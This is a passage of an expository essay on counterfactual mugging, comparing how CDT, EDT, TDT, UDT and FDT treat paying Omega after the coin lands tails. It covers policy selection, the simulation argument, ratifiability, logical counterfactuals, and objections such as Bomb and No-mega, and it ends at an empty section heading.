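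To make TDT pay, you have to add the heads branch to the graph and also restore its probability to one half, which means not updating on the coin. While heads has probability 0, the branch contributes nothing to the expected value. A TDT agent would also pay if Omega explained the game and took your answer before telling you how the coin landed, because heads would still have probability one half when you chose. In Nesov's story, you learn the result before you answer. One participant in the discussion thought the consensus was that the mugging is a pretty good reason to prefer UDT to TDT.

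### UDT and policy selection

Dai credited Nesov with the idea of solving the mugging by not updating, and said his own contribution was to make it easier to understand. Soares and Fallenstein split UDT into two ideas. The first is *policy selection*, which means comparing whole policies instead of the acts available after an observation. The second is about what else would change if your policy were different.

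Their rule for policy selection has two steps. You find the policy with the highest expected utility, then look up what it prescribes for your actual observation. If Π is the set of available policies, A() is the output of your decision algorithm, and o is your observation, the rule is:

π* = argmax over π in Π of E[u | A() = π]

act = π*(o)

"Argmax" means the policy that makes the quantity after it as large as possible. The expectation uses the probabilities from before you observe o, so o appears only in the second step. In the mugging, Π contains "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked", which have expected values of $4,950 and $0. The best policy is to pay if asked, and since Omega is asking, you pay.

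Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent using policy selection can always imitate one that updates, because "do whatever looks best after updating" is itself a policy. An updating agent can't always do the reverse. When the two methods lead to different acts, policy selection has the higher expected value beforehand.

Selecting policies can also lead an agent to refuse to pay. In one example, a researcher can perfectly predict a wealthy trading program. The researcher has a computer virus that, once released, will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if the program is almost certain to pay. Once the virus is out, a program that follows CDT pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. A program that selects policies chooses to refuse if blackmailed, because a policy of paying loses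 $100 million, while a policy of refusing loses nothing, since the researcher then never releases the virus.

Policy selection alone doesn't make you pay in every version of the mugging. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant of CDT that compares policies by their causal effects. Suppose you use this variant and, on heads, Omega consults a brain scan of you from last year. Your policy can't affect the scan, so you treat the chance that it shows a payer as fixed. A policy of paying then costs you an expected $50 and gains you nothing, so you refuse. Under the second idea in UDT, you treat the scan as another run of your algorithm, so a policy of paying also changes what Omega finds in the scan and is again worth an expected $4,950.

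One formal version of UDT, which Soares and Fallenstein call proof-based UDT, puts both ideas into a search for proofs. The environment is a program that refers to the agent's algorithm. The mugging could be written like this:

```
E():
  tails = -100    if A() = Pay, otherwise 0
  heads = 10,000  if A() = Pay, otherwise 0
  return (tails + heads) / 2
```

The agent lists the possible results from best to worst, here 4,950 and then 0. For each result, it goes through the policies and looks for a proof that choosing one leads to that result. It can prove "if A() = Pay, then E() = 4,950", so it stops and pays.

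No real computer could always carry out this search, because it would have to know in every case whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein therefore present it as a definition of choosing the best policy, not as a practical method. They also warn that the search has trouble with chance events, because it looks for proof of a definite result. This problem doesn't arise in the mugging, where the coin's odds are known and the program can return an average.

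### Acts and policies in FDT

FDT is much like UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators working out 6,288 + 1,048. If one displays 7,336, you can expect the other to do the same, although neither affects the other. In their terms, both calculators *subjunctively depend* on the same function. In the mugging, your decision on tails and Omega's forecast on heads also subjunctively depend on the same function.

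loops distinguishes two forms of FDT. In the more common one, you choose an act for the observation you have made:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[u | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is your probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is your observation. The "do" means that you set the function's output to a and follow the consequences through the graph. In the other form, you set the output of FDT(P, G), which is a whole policy, and then follow that policy. According to loops, Yudkowsky and Soares state in a footnote to their paper that they prefer this form.

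If you choose a policy, you pay, for the same reason as under UDT. If you choose an act, the answer depends on whether you have updated P on tails. When the coin lands heads, Omega predicts what your function would return for the input "tails", so setting that output to "pay" costs you $100 on tails and earns you $10,000 on heads. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 if P still gives heads a probability of one half, but −$100 if you have already updated P on tails.

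The formula uses x only as an input to the function, and the treatment of other problems suggests that P should be the earlier distribution. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does better than CDT and EDT in Parfit's hitchhiker. Once the hitchhiker has reached town and updated on it, paying the driver only loses money, so FDT can recommend paying only if P still gives some probability to being left in the desert. If P is the earlier distribution, both forms of FDT recommend paying Omega.

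Whether agents choose acts or policies matters more when agents with different observations have to coordinate. In the volunteer's dilemma with serial numbers, loops believes that agents choosing acts would treat one another's decisions as independent, because each has seen a different number, and that nobody would volunteer. Agents choosing a policy can settle on one that makes a single agent volunteer. The mugging doesn't need such coordination, because you only have a decision to make if the coin lands tails.

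### Paying because you may be a simulation

A follower of CDT can still pay after updating if they might be a simulation. Suppose that on heads, Omega makes its forecast by simulating you hearing that the coin landed tails and that Omega wants $100. The simulated person has the same experiences as you, so you can't tell which one you are.

Let s be your credence that you are. If you are the simulation, the coin really landed heads, and paying *causes* Omega to give the real person $10,000. If you are the real person, paying costs you $100. Suppose you care about the real person's money even if you are the simulation. The values are then:

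- Pay: 10,000s − 100(1 − s)
- Refuse: $0

Paying is better when 10,000s is greater than 100(1 − s), which means that s must exceed 1/101, or about 1%.

If Omega runs one simulation on heads and none on tails, you hear exactly one request whichever way the coin lands. The request is then no longer evidence of how the coin landed, so it is natural to set s at one half, which makes paying worth $4,950, the same as before the flip. In effect, s is your updated probability of heads, so it has the same break-even point as the loaded coin, where the policy of paying needs a chance of heads above 1/101.

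The argument also works for less accurate predictors. Cooper and colleagues model an imperfect predictor in Newcomb's problem as one that sometimes simulates you and sometimes guesses at random. A predictor that is right 90% of the time could simulate you 80% of the time and guess the other 20%. In the mugging, the expected number of real requests is then 0.5, and the expected number of simulated ones is 0.4. Under *Generalised Thirding*, you divide your credence in proportion to these expected numbers, so s is 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. Paying is then worth about $4,389 more than refusing.

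If the predictor is right with probability q, s is (2q − 1)/(2q). This exceeds 1/101 when q exceeds 0.505, which is also when paying is the better policy before the flip.

The argument works only if the simulation cares about the real person, since otherwise it has no reason to win them $10,000. But when s is one half, you only need to value a dollar for the real person at more than one cent of your own.

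Another difficulty is that Omega is supposed to be honest, yet it tells the simulated person that the coin landed tails when it really landed heads. If Omega's honesty rules out saying this even inside a simulation, then hearing "tails" proves that you are real, and you refuse to pay. A defender could answer that what Omega says in a simulation is part of the forecast, not a claim made to anyone.

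Omega might instead make its forecast without simulating anyone, for example by proving a theorem about your behaviour. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you could still identify with the prediction if what counts as you depends only on behaviour or function. This is harder to accept when the prediction is only a line in a proof. UDT doesn't require you to identify with the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent choosing policies acts, in a sense, *as if* it couldn't tell whether it was making a real observation or was only part of someone's prediction.

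### How far this rescues CDT

Cooper and colleagues ask how often changing your beliefs about where you are can make CDT agree with the policy that was best beforehand. In their model, a policy gives each act a probability. Other parts of the world, called dependants, act with probabilities that are functions of yours. A policy is *ratifiable* if, when you expect to follow it, no act has a higher causal expected value than the ones it prescribes. A follower of CDT can settle on such a policy without wanting to change it.

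Their results depend on how the dependants respond to your policy:

- If a dependant's behaviour could come from simulating you a fixed number of times and reacting to what the simulations do, Generalised Thirding makes the best policy ratifiable. Mathematically, the response must be a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients.
- If the response is merely continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, simulations can approximate it as closely as you like. Some sequence of ratifiable policies for these approximations then gets closer and closer to the best policies for the real problem.
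- If the response is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere, a broader rule makes the best policy ratifiable without any simulations. You give more credence to being a dependant that responds strongly to small changes in your policy.

In the mugging with one simulation, a policy of paying with probability p is worth 4,950p before the flip. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under their rules, a policy is ratifiable exactly when the slope of its value before the flip is zero or negative in the direction of every act. Here the slope towards paying is positive whenever p is below 1, so the only ratifiable policy is to pay for certain.

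In other cases, bad policies can be ratifiable too. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails. On heads, it runs two simulations of you and gives you $100 only if both pay. If you pay with probability p, your policy is worth 50p² − 50.5p dollars before the flip, so the best policy is to refuse. But under Generalised Thirding, your credence that you are one of the simulations is two thirds. If you expect the other simulation to pay, paying is worth 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33. A policy of always paying is therefore also ratifiable, although it loses 50 cents on average. The worst policy, paying with probability 0.505, is ratifiable as well, because the slope of the policy's value is zero there.

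The paper has a similar example, a twin Prisoner's Dilemma in which one twin has to choose twice. Always defecting is ratifiable, and so is cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 or 0.88. Judged beforehand, 0.88 is the best policy and 0.36 is the worst of these three. A CDT agent who starts out expecting to cooperate with probability 0.36 would have no reason to change policy.

The approach fails altogether in some cases where Omega's response jumps as your probability of paying changes. Cooper and colleagues say that in some of these cases, no reasonable theory about where you are will always make the best policy acceptable under CDT. For example, Omega might pay on heads whenever your probability of paying on tails is at least one half. The best policy is then to pay with probability exactly one half, which is worth $4,975. But you will be willing to randomize only if you value paying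 and refusing equally, so the possible gain from being part of the forecast must exactly balance the possible loss from being the real person. If Omega doubles the prize, the best policy stays the same, but the gain and loss no longer balance. You could restore the balance only by letting the size of the prize change your beliefs about where you are, which the paper's definition doesn't allow.

The results also assume that dependants randomize independently each time they act, given their policies. Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary too.

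### Whether the verdicts need impossible counterfactuals

To use FDT, you have to ask what would happen if your decision function returned a different output. If the function is deterministic, this is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,337 instead of 7,336. Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata, argues in an October 2026 post that such questions have no good answer.

She defines a *computational logical counterfactual* as a false supposition about a program, such as that it stops when it really runs forever, that it runs forever when it really stops, or that it returns a different value from the one it really returns. Her argument uses a consistent mathematical theory that can prove what any program returns if it stops. Adding the supposition that the program returned a different value creates a contradiction, from which standard logic lets you prove anything.

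Soares and Fallenstein had already noticed this danger in proof-based UDT. If a program always refuses, one can prove that it doesn't pay, and therefore also that *if* it paid, it would receive any sum you like. The proof search can therefore recommend the wrong policy for such a program.

FDT needs a way to follow the consequences of a false supposition without this collapse. jessicata argues that finding one is a philosophical problem as well as a technical one. She goes further, holding that computational logical counterfactuals don't exist and that FDT is therefore ill-defined. She limits her criticism to the formula for FDT and explicitly sets aside TDT, UDT and a logical form of EDT.

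If she is right, FDT has no well-defined answer to the mugging, even though its supporters say that you should pay. But you can use policy selection in the mugging by comparing agents you could build to play the game. One that pays gains $4,950 on average, and one that refuses gains nothing. Both agents are possible, so you can compare them without asking what either would get by returning an output it doesn't return.

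An agent already playing the game can make a similar comparison. In a discussion of FDT, Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option, which might well be true. Before the flip, being the kind of agent who pays has an expected value of $4,950. The agent still has to use the coin's probabilities from before the flip, as in any form of policy selection, but it doesn't have to imagine that a computation had a different result.

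Proof-based UDT also avoids the trap when the agent applies it to itself. Suppose the agent could prove that it would not choose some policy. It could then prove that the policy would lead to the best result, so it would choose that policy, contradicting its first proof. This can't happen because the mathematics is consistent. In the mugging, the agent needs only an ordinary "if" statement, "if A() = Pay, then E() = 4,950", which follows directly from the program for the game.

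These methods are easy to apply here because Nesov specifies how the prize depends on what you would do. Someone who met a real predictor would have to work that out without a general theory. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an opponent who does what you do 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. You can simply state the 80% in a story, but they know of no satisfactory general method for finding such a dependence in a detailed description of two machines.

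## Whether to pay after the coin has landed

The main disagreement about the mugging is whether someone should pay if they first hear of the game when Omega asks for the $100, too late to commit to paying. Julian Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, asks what could motivate a person who wasn't born an updateless agent to act like one. Acting that way seems bad in the person's current judgment, so they need a better reason than that UDT recommends it. Stastny distinguishes four motives, which don't all apply to the same people.

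| Motive for paying | Does it apply if you never committed? | Can a follower of CDT have it? |
|---|---|---|
| You made a general commitment earlier | No | Yes, if you made it before Omega's forecast |
| You care about what happens on heads | Yes, if you think that branch may exist | No |
| You may be Omega's simulation | Yes | Yes |
| You reject every theory that updates | Yes | No, you would have to give up CDT |

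### Wishing you had bound yourself

Many people who would pay reason from the commitment they would have made:

1. If you had known about the game before the toss, you would have bound yourself to pay.
2. A good method of deciding never leaves you wishing you had bound yourself to act against it.
3. So a good method of deciding leads you to pay, even though nothing binds you.

The second premise is attractive because binding yourself is inconvenient. Nesov's penalty contract works only if you have time to find a third party who will sign it. Someone who does what they would have agreed to do by contract gets the benefit of every such contract without the trouble and expense of making it.

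Side bets make the loss from refusing look less like bad luck. Suppose two people can bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss, and only one of them would pay Omega. The refuser doesn't bet and ends with $0. The payer bets $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the payer gets $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet, which leaves $4,950. If it lands tails, the payer wins the bet and gives Omega $100, which also leaves $4,950. Whatever the refuser bets, the payer can choose a bet that leaves them $4,950 ahead of the refuser however the coin lands. But anyone who can place these bets knows about the game early enough to commit to paying, so the bets don't help someone who hears about it too late to commit.

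The best reply to the argument is that if you bind yourself, you no longer make the later decision. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that you should commit to one box if you can do so before the prediction. He describes this as turning your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan instead of deciding from its own information and goals. Even if becoming such an automaton is wise, acting like one may be unwise when you are still free to choose. If you wish you had bound yourself, being free has left you worse off, but it doesn't follow that you should act as if you weren't free.

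Many people still find the argument compelling. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class followed EDT. The one-boxers argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there. After some discussion, many of them agreed that this reasoning also supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise. Before any predictor turns up, and without having to know about Omega's game, you make one general resolution to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. When Omega asks for the $100, you pay out of something like loyalty to your past self, and you can admit that the payment is irrational at that moment. The post compares this to telling yourself at night to get up early, which can get you out of bed even if you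 don't feel like it in the morning.

This is a good reason to make the resolution today, but it gives you no reason to pay if you haven't made one. If you resolve to pay only after Omega has told you that the coin landed tails, you already know that the resolution will cost you $100 and bring you nothing.

Suppose Omega makes its forecast on Monday, you make the resolution on Tuesday, and Omega asks for the money on Wednesday. Stastny points out that whether you should pay then depends on the theory you held when you made the resolution. If you held CDT, the resolution comes too late to cover this case, like the rewrite of a CDT program that Omega has already studied. If you held EDT, the resolution can cover it, because making the resolution is evidence of what Omega had already found in you. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* replies that people hardly face this difficulty,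 since nobody has been modelling them in enough detail. That is reasonable about ordinary life, but Nesov's Omega might well have modelled you in that much detail.

### Meeting Omega again

Paying could also be an investment:

1. You may meet more honest predictors who offer you games like this one.
2. If you pay now, they will expect you to pay then.
3. A later game is worth $4,950 to you if the predictor expects you to pay, and nothing if it doesn't.
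4. So you should pay now if another game is likely enough.

Even a small chance of a later game can be enough to justify paying. If refusing now would ruin your chances in one later game, paying is worthwhile when the probability of that game is above 100/4,950, or about 2%.

The weak point is the link between this game and later ones. You could refuse today and resolve to pay from the next game onwards. A predictor that understands you would see the resolution and reward you for it, and you would keep today's $100. But you might say "from the next game onwards" every time and never pay, and Omega would foresee that. You benefit only if you really will stop postponing. One participant in a forum discussion of the mugging similarly said that agents still learning how to reason could refuse a finite number of muggings before settling on a policy of paying, but that refusing forever would be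 a mistake.

Nesov's condition that you never meet Omega again removes this motive. The motive also disappears if Omega returns but never tosses another coin. In this variant, Omega asks for another $100 each week because the original toss came up tails, and it would have paid $10,000 each week if the toss had come up heads. Before the toss, each week has an expected value of $4,950, so an updateless agent pays $5,200 a year for as long as Omega keeps asking. Someone paying as an investment would stop after the first week, since no future payment depends on a new toss. People who feel comfortable paying once but not for 20 years may have been thinking of the $100 as a small payment for a good reputation.

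Doubt about decision theory provides another reason to pay. Suppose you are 98% sure that you should refuse, but give a 2% chance to the view that you should value policies from before the flip. If you weight the stakes by these chances, paying gains 0.02 × $4,950 = $99 and loses 0.98 × $100 = $98. This assumes that a dollar of expected value before the flip counts the same as a dollar you are certain to lose, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. It also hedges between the two answers without giving evidence for either. You would probably want a stronger argument if Omega asked for your hand instead of $100 and offered to save your life on heads.

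### Caring about what happens on heads

You might pay for the sake of the version of you who sees heads:

1. If you are someone who pays, that version of you receives $10,000.
2. You care about that version, at least a little.
3. So you should give up $100 for their benefit.

If both branches are equally real, even slight concern for what happens on heads is enough reason to pay on tails. According to Stastny, this reason applies even to someone who never had a chance to commit, and it lets a follower of EDT pay without changing theories. A follower of CDT still refuses, because paying on tails doesn't cause anything to happen on heads.

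The concern is easiest to understand if the other branch exists. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a response to an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes a quantum coin that you have tossed and covered with your hand. When you look, you split into someone who saw heads and someone who saw tails, and both descend from the person who hadn't looked yet. The notes extend this to algorithms that run in several places, and conclude that no further fact settles which of them is really you. If you accept this, ignoring the person who saw heads may seem arbitrary.

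But Nesov ruled out this kind of coin. If his deterministic coin lands heads in only one branch in 1,000, a policy of paying gains $10 and loses $99.90 on average across all the branches, so you should refuse even if you care about every branch equally. To pay in Nesov's problem, you have to care about a branch that is almost entirely imaginary.

Some people care about imaginary outcomes, and decision theory neither forbids nor requires this. An agent could want money only in the actual world, and the argument gives such an agent no reason to pay.

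A stronger version of the argument holds that you *should* care about heads, because you did before the toss. Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, notes that updating on the coin is much like a change in what you want. Expected value multiplies probability by value, so setting either to zero for heads leads to the same choice. It makes no difference to your earlier self whether you later stop believing in heads or stop caring about it, because you lose the $4,950 either way.

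However, this happens whenever you learn anything. Once you know that your train has left from platform 2, you stop giving any weight to the possibility that it will leave from platform 5, and nobody would call this a betrayal of the version of you waiting there. Defenders of paying need to explain why the mugging is different. They can say that, unlike at the station, what you do now determines what you would have received if the coin had landed the other way. That is true, but it is the original reason for evaluating policies from the standpoint before the flip, so the appeal to caring adds little.

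Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the best way to build a successful agent for a world like ours is to make a CDT agent care what happens to other people. If you care about your twin's prison sentence as much as your own, staying silent is the better choice in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the twin does. Such an agent would also pay a real winner in the two-person coin-flip game, but would still refuse to pay Omega. Schwarz concedes that it would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks such situations practically never arise.

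### Giving up money for certain

The simplest case for refusing uses a principle known as *guaranteed payoffs*:

1. You know exactly what each act will bring you. Paying leaves you $100 poorer, and refusing leaves you where you were.
2. When you know exactly what each act will bring, you should choose the one that brings more.
3. So you should refuse.

Defenders of paying can reply that following the principle in the second premise leads to disaster in other problems. In Parfit's hitchhiker, someone who follows it would refuse to pay once in town, so the driver leaves them in the desert. In Newcomb's problem, if a friend told you what was in the opaque box, you would know exactly what each act would bring. If you followed the principle, you would then take both boxes whatever the friend said. Someone who would still take one box rejects the principle.

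A follower of EDT can avoid this second point by taking one box while the contents are unknown and both once they are known. The hitchhiker's refusal also harms a person who is really in the desert, whereas refusing Omega loses money only if the coin lands heads.

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case called *Bomb*, in which abandoning the principle does you much more harm. You must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected you to take Right, and left it empty otherwise. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. In a note, she tells you that she expected you to take Right, so there is a bomb in Left. If you take Left, you will burn to death. You are the last person in the universe, so no one will learn from your example.

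Before the prediction, a policy of taking Right costs $100, while a policy of taking Left gives you a 10⁻²⁴ chance of dying. Left is therefore the better policy unless you value avoiding this death at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill argues that FDT recommends Left even with the note in front of you, and he considers this a strong reason to reject the theory.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts the conclusion for a similar case with a visible bomb. A person who had made the general resolution would be loyal to it and take Left. The post adds that whether anyone could bring themselves to do this is an empirical question.

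Defenders can also point out that someone who would take Left almost never sees a bomb. This makes the policy look less reckless, but the same defense doesn't work in the mugging, where people who would pay see tails half the time, though they then lose only $100. The two cases therefore test different intuitions. If you refuse to burn but would pay Omega, you may be following a policy only when it requires a small sacrifice. You would then need a principle for how much to sacrifice for the sake of a past standpoint, and the argument from commitment doesn't supply one.

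### Whether you know that the coin landed tails

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends paying by arguing that you don't know what your act will bring. In its thought experiment *Identical Rooms*, Omega tosses a coin and puts you to sleep in one of two identical white rooms, depending on the result. When you wake up, a pill has made you forget what happened just before you fell asleep. You can take a box or leave it. The box contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails.

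Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, so you should take it. The post argues that it makes no sense to ask whether you should take it *if the coin landed tails*, because you can't tell how it landed. According to the post, counterfactual mugging has the same structure if Omega predicts your choice by simulating you, because you would then hear "tails" however the coin landed. Likewise, a person who reads the note in *Bomb* may be the predictor's simulation, which can take Left without burning.

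If you can't tell whether you are the simulation, the first premise of the argument from guaranteed payoffs is false. But one commenter asked what would happen if the predictor in *Bomb* carefully analysed your brain instead of simulating you. You would then have no particular reason to think you were a simulation, yet FDT would apparently still recommend Left. Another commenter replied that FDT doesn't require you to wonder whether you are simulated. If so, the possibility of being a simulation can't be the general reason for following FDT's advice, although it may be a good reason in some cases.

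The rooms also differ from the mugging because the person who takes the box keeps the prize, whereas a simulated person has to want the money for someone else. Stastny describes a case where they wouldn't. Suppose your only goal is to make paperclips. Omega could simulate a version of you that decides in the same way but wants staplers. It would still learn how you decide, but neither version would have any reason to help the other. Stastny thinks this is mainly a problem for followers of CDT. Simulating a very large mind in full would also take a lot of computation, and a coarser simulation might decide differently.

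In the discussion under *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reader quoted a similar defence, that a person facing blackmail might be only a hypothetical version of themselves. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real one, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. This is a fair reply if the predictor has only reasoned about him, but his certainty is harder to justify if the predictor has run a conscious simulation that also thinks it is the real one.

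### Good dispositions and bad acts

Schwarz's main objection to FDT doesn't depend on how predictors work. Applied to the mugging, it can be put like this:

1. A disposition can be worth having because of how others respond to it, even if it sometimes leads you to act badly.
2. Omega's prize is a response to your disposition to pay. The payment itself brings you nothing.
3. So the disposition to pay can be worth having even if you shouldn't pay.

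In Schwarz's own example, you can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer probably wouldn't have targeted the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane. You are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. Similarly, once Omega has asked for the $100, you can't choose for the coin to have landed heads.

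Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Defenders of FDT usually argue that people with the right dispositions end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on whether you compare only how well people do once they face a given choice, or also count how their dispositions affect the choices they face. In the mugging, refusers do better by $100 on the first measure, while payers do better by $4,950 on average on the second, which includes the people who saw heads.

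Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He concedes that he can't prove this test is better. An engineer designing an agent before the toss would have good reason to use the other test.

Even an engineer wouldn't always choose FDT, because someone might punish agents for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair, since someone could just as easily punish agents for using any other theory. They claim an advantage for FDT only in fair problems, where the outcome depends on what you do or would do. Schwarz objects that this definition favours FDT. A follower of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the outcome depends on a box whose contents you can't control.

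Still, Omega differs from someone who punishes FDT's users for their theory. Those users can't avoid the punishment by acting differently, whereas Omega gives the prize to anyone who would pay, whether because of UDT, a promise or a whim. A follower of CDT could get it by being willing to pay. The mugging therefore isn't rigged against refusers, but this doesn't show that paying is rational once the prize can no longer be won.

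Schwarz also gives a case, *Procreation*, in which followers of FDT live worse lives than followers of CDT. You know having a child would make you miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not exist. You have reason to believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you probably wouldn't exist. So FDT recommends having a child, even though you already exist and your choice can't change that.

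A commenter objected that the story leads to an endless regress. If each generation exists only because the one before it reasoned in this way, the first ancestor to face the choice had no such reason to have a child. Schwarz replied that he hadn't meant the link between the generations to be certain, so the case involves no contradiction. With a looser link, the father may have had a child for some other reason. *Procreation* then resembles the mugging in that you make yourself worse off because of a fact you already know to be settled. But the payer in the mugging had an even chance of a large prize, whereas followers of FDT in *Procreation* are miserable in every generation.

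The two sides agree about which contract to sign, which agent to build and which disposition to hope for. One side calls the payment rational, and the other calls it an irrational act that follows from a disposition worth having. The disagreement is practical for someone who doesn't have the disposition, because they still have to decide whether to hand over the $100. If someone already has it, both sides expect them to pay and disagree only about the word "rational".

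### A predictor who rewards refusal

The arguments so far grant that paying was the best policy before the flip. The case of No-mega, the honest predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega, challenges this too:

1. Before you met either predictor, you could have met No-mega instead of Omega.
2. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best before it met anyone.
3. If the two were equally likely, that policy was to refuse.
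4. So even an updateless agent should refuse.

At equal odds, a policy of paying is worth $2,475 and a policy of refusing is worth $5,000. Meeting Omega doesn't change these figures for an agent that never updates.

There could also be a third predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *paid* Omega. Let w be your earlier chance of meeting Omega, n your chance of meeting No-mega and m your chance of meeting this third predictor. The two policies are worth:

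- Pay if Omega asks: 4,950w + 10,000m
- Refuse if Omega asks: 10,000n

Paying is better when n − m is less than 0.495w. If No-mega and its opposite are equally likely, they cancel out and you should pay. If m is zero, you break even when No-mega is about half as likely as Omega, as before.

*Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a forum discussion of this objection, includes the reply that muggers are more likely than anti-muggers. One way to support this is to give simpler possibilities a higher prior probability, halving it for every extra binary digit in the shortest description. A full description of No-mega has to include Omega's game, because No-mega rewards people for how they would act in it. If that took one extra digit, No-mega would be half as likely as Omega, and refusing would still be slightly better. Two extra digits would make No-mega a quarter as likely, and paying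 would be better. With 100 extra digits, No-mega would be so unlikely that you could ignore it.

But a predictor could reward refusal without knowing anything about Omega. It might reward everyone who keeps their money when strangers ask for it, which is a simpler rule than Omega's. Suppose you assign a probability of one in a billion to Omega's game, 101 in a billion to predictors who reward stinginess, and 100 in a billion to predictors who reward generosity. If each of them pays $10,000, then n − m is one in a billion, which is more than 0.495w, so you should refuse. The less likely Omega's game was to begin with, the smaller the difference between n and m needed to make refusing the better choice.

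Supporters of FDT object that you can invent scenarios in which any theory does badly. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that critics who do this to FDT overlook symmetry, and would never judge another way of making decisions so strictly. You can equally imagine someone who rewards people for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, or for defecting against a twin. Unless you have a reason to expect one kind of meddler more than its opposite, it seems sensible to ignore both.

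This is a good defence of the thought experiment, because Nesov was free to describe a world with no other predictors. A participant in the UDT discussion said that thought experiments test particular features of a theory, so if odd possibilities interfere, you should change the experiment to exclude them. The defence is less helpful to someone who really meets Omega. Symmetry makes n and m roughly equal, but that person needs their difference to be small compared with w, which may be tiny.

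### Which beliefs count as "before the flip"

The author of *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* put the problem as a dilemma. If an agent updates on meeting Omega, why doesn't it also update on the coin? If it updates on neither, then its answer depends on the beliefs it had before it learned anything about Omega. With equal chances of meeting Omega and No-mega, the best policy changes twice as you drop possibilities:

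| What you still treat as possible | Pay | Refuse | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either predictor, either side of the coin | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| Omega only, either side of the coin | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Omega only, tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

An updateless agent can answer part of the dilemma, because it can ignore some possibilities without updating. In the umbrella example, what you do on hearing "rain" doesn't affect the outcome on days when the forecast is "dry", so you can ignore those days without lowering their probability.

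In the same way, an updateless agent can ignore worlds in which nobody responds to how it would treat Omega. It can't ignore heads, because Omega then responds to what the agent would do on tails. No-mega responds to this too, so the agent can't ignore No-mega either. The agent pays only if its prior gives No-mega a low enough probability.

The usual argument for paying relies on the middle row of the table, in which you know the rules but not how the coin landed. In Nesov's story, you were never in this position, because you learned the rules and the result together. You have to construct it by removing the result from your present beliefs. The rules make this convenient, since they include the coin's odds and leave out No-mega. But they give no reason why a person facing Omega should act on these constructed beliefs instead of their actual ones.

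You could go back to beliefs you actually held, but then you would have to choose a date, and some of your earlier beliefs were probably foolish. Suppose that when you were eight, you thought there was a 1% chance that a god punishes anyone willing to gamble, and that the punishment would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. By those beliefs, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 − 0.01 × $1,000,000 = −$5,050, so you should refuse. You could instead use the beliefs you would have held at eight if you had known what you now know about religion and probability. But then you would have to justify including that knowledge while leaving out how the coin landed.

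Going back further, to a very broad prior, doesn't solve the problem. In the discussion of *In defense of open-minded UDT*, a critic worries that such a prior contains enough strange possibilities to make UDT obey "random imperatives from imaginary Gods". The reply is that other Bayesian agents have the same difficulty. For example, an agent that thinks a god will reward it after death for not eating apples may avoid apples all its life.

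The comparison is fair for gods whose existence nothing in this life could disprove. But evidence can rule out many other possibilities, and an agent that updates then stops acting on them. For instance, it ignores No-mega once it learns that it has met Omega and that No-mega doesn't exist. An updateless agent may keep making sacrifices for a possibility long after ruling it out, so a bad prior can harm it for longer.

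Soto accepts that you should be updateless if you only want to maximize expected value according to your prior. But you then also stop correcting the prior. Soto illustrates the danger with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose winning is worth 10, swerving is worth 0 and a crash is worth −100. If you are 95% confident that the other driver will swerve, a commitment to drive straight is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Two updateless drivers with this prior will both commit and crash.

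A driver who watches the other before deciding can avoid the crash, but an opponent who knows this can commit to driving straight and force the watcher to swerve. Soto sees this as a basic trade-off, since learning helps you respond to the world but also lets others exploit how you will respond. There are many ways to update on some facts and not others, and Soto doubts that any simple rule identifies the right one.

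The same difficulty affects Stastny's fourth motive, rejecting every theory that updates. Stastny thinks the best reason to reject these theories is that they have trouble with questions about which observer you are. Some combinations of an updating theory and a rule for answering those questions leave you open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Someone who adopts UDT for this reason still needs a prior, and Stastny sees no settled way to choose one.

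In Nesov's version, at least the part of the prior about the coin is easy to agree on. The coin was fair, so anyone who knew nothing about the toss beyond the rules would have put the chance of heads at one half.

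## Coins settled long ago, and a card game with the same structure

Omega could also base the game on a fact that was fixed long before you heard of it. It is then harder to say what probability you should use than with a fair coin.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

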